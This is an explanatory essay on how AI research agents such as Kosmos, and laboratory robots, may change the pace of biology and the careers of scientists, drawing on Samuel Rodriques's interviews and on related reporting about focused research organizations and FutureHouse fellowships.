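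Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that faster thinking can't speed up biology much, and names Rodriques among those who promise too much. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering. If a task takes up a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If reading and thinking up hypotheses take 5 percent of the time, making them 100 times faster makes the whole project only 1.05 times faster. The other 95 percent goes to work such as growing cells, breeding mice with the right genes, and recruiting volunteers.

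The time saved depends heavily on *p*, the share of a project spent on analysis. If analysis takes six months of a five-year project, removing it entirely saves 10 percent of the time. But if a scientist reanalyses existing data, analysis is nearly the whole project. By Amdahl's law, faster analysis could therefore greatly speed up the discoveries Rodriques hopes to find in existing data, but would save much less time on discoveries that need new data.

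Experiments can also become faster without robots. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up in San Francisco that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept veterinarians and researchers on standby.

### Why hands come last

Rodriques expects machines to take over thinking long before they take over laboratory work. He told Duoto that human senses and movement have been evolving for about 500 million years, but human reasoning for only a few million. Evolution has had far longer to refine the skills that people hardly notice using. A biologist can tilt a tube towards the light at the right angle to see what is inside, but a robot with a camera struggles to do the same. In his laboratory, a broken gasket once leached a chemical into the cell cultures and interfered with the results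 without anyone knowing. He regards running experiments with robots as "ultimately a sensing problem", and a machine that can't sense well is unlikely to detect a fault like that.

The evolutionary argument is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Vision is about as old as movement, yet computers could recognise objects in photographs years before they could write a decent essay.

In his other, stronger argument, Rodriques compares laboratory work to building cars. To make 100,000 identical cars, a company builds an assembly line of specialised robots, which become useless if it decides to make a helicopter. To make a single car of a new kind, it uses a machine shop. He thinks discovery is mostly machine-shop work, in which a graduate student does each experiment once. Programming a specialised robot for an experiment that nobody will repeat is rarely worth the trouble. This is why FutureHouse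 became interested in humanoid robots, which might use the same benches and tools as people.

In February 2026, Carroll made much the same prediction from experience. As a new doctoral student, Carroll cycled to a supermarket, bought a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water, because something in it helps plant cells regrow their walls. Biology depends on many odd jobs like this. Carroll expects robots to take over large-scale tests one by one, and to reach the odd jobs only around the time they can do plumbing and electrical work, or later.

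In 2024, Rodriques told Freethink he was optimistic that within five years robots would be able to work in existing laboratories, handling pipettes and putting plates into centrifuges. But he said they were very far from having the dexterity to pick up a mouse, anaesthetise it and inject a substance into its tail vein, which biologists also need to do. In December 2025, he told Hard Fork that laboratory robots would be "totally transformative" but were "not at all there yet".

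The most impressive systems of 2026 are closer to Rodriques's assembly line than to his machine shop. In Boston, Ginkgo Bioworks runs one-armed robots in glass cases, with a track carrying equipment between them. According to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, Ginkgo and OpenAI had a model write the recipes for making a protein. The system ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost by 40 percent. People still supplied the questions and the constraints. Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, used to rush designing an experiment to leave time for pipetting, but now she spends longer on the design and lets the robots work overnight.

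Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system can identify questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results with minimal human help. Yeast is easy for a robot to work with because it grows quickly in small wells of liquid. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

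Rodriques's five-year forecast runs until 2029, so it may still come true. His claim about the order of events already looks right, because AI can now run a closed loop of research on yeast, while people still have to do most animal work by hand. Better robots also wouldn't remove every delay. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, points out that these labs can't make cells grow faster.

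### Curing all diseases in a decade

Trials in human patients cause the longest delays. When the hosts of Hard Fork asked Rodriques about AI company heads' predictions that AI would cure all or most diseases within a decade or two, he said, "A decade is crazy." Scientists already know how to cure a huge number of diseases in mice, where they can simply run the experiments, but trials in people are slow.

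Rodriques asked the hosts to imagine that a drug already existed that completely stopped ageing between 25 and 65. It would take five or ten years to find out that it worked, because people of that age don't change visibly from one year to the next. To test an ordinary drug, a company has to make a large amount of it, pure enough for humans. It also has to build relationships with doctors, find enough willing patients (for some diseases there are very few), give them the drug and wait. Rodriques thinks this would be slow even without regulation. He expects an enormous leap in medicine over 30 years, but says nobody knows whether curing every disease is possible.

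He also described how he could be wrong. Very capable models might find biomarkers (measurements such as the level of a substance in the blood) that show whether a treatment is working long before the patient's health changes. Researchers could then use these biomarkers instead of some full trials, a possibility he called "not crazy".

For the imaginary ageing drug, a reliable blood test might cut the wait from ten years to a few months. But someone would first have to show that people whose scores improve stay healthy for longer. Blood samples stored decades ago could show which measurements predict a long life, but to learn whether a drug that changes the measurement also lengthens life, researchers would have to give people the drug and wait at least once. The test would then save time on each later drug that worked in the same way, though a company would still have to make each one and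 find patients to take it.

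## What happens to scientific careers and institutions

Rodriques spent six months in 2019 analysing the data from his doctorate. He told Hard Fork that he was making about $40,000 a year and had great opportunities waiting elsewhere, so a student in his position would have good reason to welcome Kosmos. But a doctorate should also train students to be scientists, and those six months were part of his training. Rodriques has said little about how students will learn to judge an analysis if they no longer do one themselves.

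Some of those months probably taught him nothing. A student with a large dataset spends days converting files and fixing code, but also finds out that a striking pattern came from one bad batch of samples, or that an effect vanishes under a different statistical test. People need that kind of experience to catch Kosmos's mistakes. Rodriques wants people to decide what is worth pursuing and to check the results, but many scientists learn to do both by doing the work he would now give to Kosmos.

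Information Matters' *In Defense of Human-Led Science* (2026) objects more broadly that people who talk about accelerating science usually mean more papers and more drugs, but "doing science is not the same thing as producing science", because scientists also develop judgement about which questions matter. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) counts educating young minds among the reasons academia exists. Edison's customers may not care about training scientists, since a drug company wants the drug. But in ten years that company will still need somebody who can tell a good analysis from a bad one, and it will probably look for that person at a university.

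A student could still learn a lot with an agent's help, for example by analysing a dataset by hand, running Kosmos on the same data, and working out why the results differ. Kosmos would answer overnight, while a busy supervisor might take weeks. Chess players train in a similar way with programs they cannot beat. Times Higher Education's *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* similarly recommends that researchers and language models review each other's contributions. The exercise only works if the student does the analysis before looking at Kosmos's answer, and a student who badly wants to graduate has a strong incentive to look first.

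Universities would also need a new way to decide who deserves a doctorate. White told Duoto that FutureHouse would eventually evaluate its agents the way one evaluates a doctoral student, by whether they have good ideas, scope them correctly, make progress and write a paper. Once an agent can pass that test, a good paper is much weaker evidence of a student's ability. The economist Torgler complains in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* that universities and funders still treat finished work as evidence of individual competence. Torgler would rather they assessed whether researchers can choose consequential questions, recognise failure and adapt an argument to changed conditions. An examiner could test the last of these by changing one assumption in a thesis and asking the student what follows.

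Rodriques forecasts that machines will master thinking long before laboratory work. If so, students would do less analysis and more pipetting for some years. The people who ran Robin's experiments knew enough to change its plan, for example by using beads in place of photoreceptor fragments. A student who had only followed an agent's plans might not know when such a change was safe.

### Scientists in 20 years

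Gradient Dissent's podcast interview with Rodriques, *He Raised $70M to Cure Every Disease With AI* (2026), covered whether the world will need human scientists in 20 years, among other topics. In other interviews, he has mostly talked about the nearer future and a shortage of scientists. He told Hard Fork that "there's so much more science that we can do than we have scientists".

A shortage of scientists today doesn't guarantee them jobs later. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million a year, each scientist costs $100,000, and each runs 20 experiments a year at $5,000 apiece, the low end of what Rodriques says it costs to gather data. The laboratory can afford five scientists and 100 experiments. If AI let each scientist run ten times as many experiments, as Rodriques hoped in 2023, one scientist's 200 experiments would cost $1 million a year. The laboratory could then afford slightly less than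 one scientist and about 180 experiments. It would need $5.5 million a year to keep all five scientists fully occupied.

The outlook is better for scientists who work with existing data. At the promotional price of $200 a run, a laboratory could have Kosmos do ten times as many analyses for little extra money, and the laboratory would then need more people to read and check them. Demand for scientists therefore depends partly on whether funders pay for more experiments or somebody makes them much cheaper. If agents also take over most of the checking, even scientists who work with existing data may have less to do.

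Rodriques also hoped in 2023 that AI scientists would spread science "laterally" by giving more people access to it. A doctor or patient group with a good question might then do research that now requires a trained biologist. More people would be doing science, but this would not necessarily create more jobs for people with doctorates.

In the meantime, scientists can also supply data to the people building agents. Rodriques told Duoto that a human-level AI scientist would require much more data on how people do science, including recordings of how they talk about it, and that almost none exists. A laboratory that supplied such recordings would help train its own competition. When Rodriques spoke in March 2025, people designed and performed most of FutureHouse's experiments. He expected AI to assist them next, followed by general-purpose robots guided by AI. If that happens, junior scientists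 will have very little to do at the bench.

### Teams instead of professors

Rodriques wanted to reorganize science before he started building AI scientists. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020), Rodriques and Adam Marblestone argued that some important projects suit neither universities nor companies. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages people from working in large coordinated teams. Companies reward teamwork but have little reason to make something that everyone can use for free. Marblestone told MIT that he, Rodriques and others had learned this from trying to start large brain-mapping projects.

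Rodriques and Marblestone proposed the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit that works on a single problem and produces a tool, a dataset or a process for other scientists. A chief executive would run it like a start-up, with a full-time team from universities and industry. It would get $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant, and would then normally close. They asked the next US administration to create 16 FROs for about $1 billion. They wanted a single programme manager to help choose the projects, because review committees tend to avoid risky ideas that experts disagree about.

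The idea of focused research organizations has gained support. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, written for Issues in Science and Technology by the founders of an organization that sets them up, reported almost a dozen launches in four years. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a pilot programme worth up to $1 billion to launch independent research organizations. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* credits Rodriques and Marblestone with first proposing the idea. An NSF official said teams would no longer have to stop and apply for more money with each new idea. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *$1.5B NSF X-Labs Fund Agile, High-Stakes Research for 10 Years*, the agency's X-Labs initiative provides $1.5 billion over a decade for teams that spend three to seven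 years on a well-defined problem.

None of this depends on AI, which the 2020 proposal hardly mentions, but AI agents strengthen the case for FROs that produce data. If Kosmos can analyse a dataset overnight, good new datasets become the scarce resource, and university laboratories often can't produce very large ones.

FutureHouse resembles a focused research organization (FRO) but isn't one. Rodriques told Duoto that he and Marblestone had specified a five-year limit, a particular scale of funding and clear milestones for FROs partly to make the model "palatable to a certain set of funders". FutureHouse has no five-year limit, and it did without milestones because nobody in 2023 could write sensible ones for building an AI scientist. It promised a flat structure and small teams of biologists and AI researchers, in which seniority, tenure and even disciplines "may blur".

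Rodriques has not said much about what that blurring would mean for a career. A flat team may suit a talented 27-year-old, who can lead a project without waiting for a professorship. But tenure lets a scientist spend ten years on a question no funder likes, and an FRO that closes after five years can't offer that. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted departing staff to get help with the transition, but did not say where those people would go.

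A larger gap in the plan is training. The 2020 proposal would staff FROs with "well-trained professionals", whom someone else would have to train. A few dozen FROs could easily hire from universities. But if FROs became the normal way to do science, and agents did the analysis that students now learn on, it is hard to see who would train the next generation of professionals.

In *Why I Left European Science* (2025), Rodriques says he had always told himself he would be an academic only if he could avoid writing grants, teaching and being on a tenure clock (the deadline for earning a permanent post). The Francis Crick Institute offered him a job without any of these, plus almost $1 million a year in support. He praises its leaders and thinks Britain should give it more money, but says he left because of slow procedures and a culture that penalizes ambition.

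One Friday afternoon, Rodriques brought samples to the institute's sequencing facility, hoping to have data in a day or two. Staff told him to submit a form, which they would process the week after next because the person responsible was on leave. Then they would arrange a meeting to discuss his requirements. They were bewildered when he asked to use a small sequencing machine sitting idle in front of him. Another time, health and safety regulators inspected his laboratory because he had stacked two ovens, which were designed to stack, without filing a risk assessment.

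These stories come from one unhappy employee explaining why he moved to San Francisco, but they show a kind of delay that AI agents don't shorten. Kosmos could have analysed the sequencing data overnight, but Rodriques would still have waited more than a week for someone to read his form.

### Fellows and free runs

FutureHouse offers a postdoctoral fellowship for people who have recently finished a doctorate. It pays $125,000 a year plus benefits, about three times what Rodriques earned as a student. According to FutureHouse, fellows also get computing resources, a wet lab, help from software engineers and access to Kosmos. They spend the first month in San Francisco and then split their time between FutureHouse and the lab of an academic co-adviser, if they have one. The fellowship lasts a year, and some fellows can stay for a second.

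The projects fit Rodriques's division of labour well. FutureHouse's *A fellowship for scientists building the future of discovery* describes Blake Lash's search for the molecular mechanisms that parasitic worms use to calm the human immune system. The work involves 800 worm genomes and millions of DNA and protein sequences, far more than one person could examine. Lash has an important question and a reason to think the answer is in the data, and he uses AI to search for it.

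Applicants must already have "independent research ability" and a clear vision for their research, so the fellowship rewards scientific judgement more than it teaches it. FutureHouse's *Meet the team* listed only seven active fellows in November 2026. The salary suggests that Rodriques's organizations highly value biologists who can direct agents, but seven posts paid for by a nonprofit are poor evidence of how many such people the wider economy will employ.

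Edison Scientific's *Apply to the Edison Platform ACU Grant* (2025) invited academics, including doctoral students, to apply for up to five grants of 100 Kosmos runs each. Applicants needed a complex dataset they had already checked for quality. Winners had four months to use the runs and had to publish a report that included human validation of the findings. If checking a run took 6.5 working days, as in the earlier illustration, one student would need two and a half years to check all 100. A sensible student would check a few findings very carefully and ignore most of the rest, and choosing which to check is good practice in scientific taste.

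Access for everyone else has become less generous. Academics used to get 650 free credits a month, enough for three Kosmos runs at the rate used for the grants. In *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, Rodriques (2026) replaced the monthly credits with a single allotment of 2,000 and promised a new free tier within a few months. He also announced a rebuilt Kosmos for drug companies. It can take feedback from a researcher while it works, which would suit a student much better than the old version, but researchers had to apply for access. FutureHouse says it created the fellowship because powerful AI might otherwise stay in too few hands, but Edison's need to earn money works against wider access.

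### Why laboratories change slowly

Most students won't face these problems immediately, because most laboratories have changed less than the publicity suggests. Rodriques told Hard Fork in December 2025 that people would be shocked by how little AI had altered the life of a working scientist. He called scientists "extremely conservative" and gave a good reason for it. Biologists usually don't fully understand why an experiment works, so they keep using a protocol that has worked before. They could test whether each step is necessary, but there are far too many things to test. A protocol with 20 steps and two ways of doing each has more than a million possible versions.

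This explains why a biologist might refuse to let an agent redesign an experiment, but not why the same biologist would refuse to give Kosmos a finished dataset, since a bad analysis can't spoil a finished experiment. For Kosmos, the bigger obstacles are probably the time it takes to check the results and the work of preparing the data. Rodriques expected biologists to adopt AI quickly for coding and literature searches, where they can try it at little risk. He thought they would take up tools like Kosmos only after seeing other people get great results with them.

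Scientists may feel that pressure already. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) describes a *Nature* analysis of 41 million natural science papers. It found that scientists who use AI tools publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by nearly 5 percent, and their engagement with one another's work falls by 22 percent. AI may not have caused the extra papers, because ambitious scientists with good funding may be quicker to adopt it. Nearly all the tools in the study are also older than Kosmos. Still, hiring committees count papers whatever the cause. A student who takes six months to learn to do an analysis by hand may have to compete for jobs with people who let an agent do it and published three papers in the meantime.
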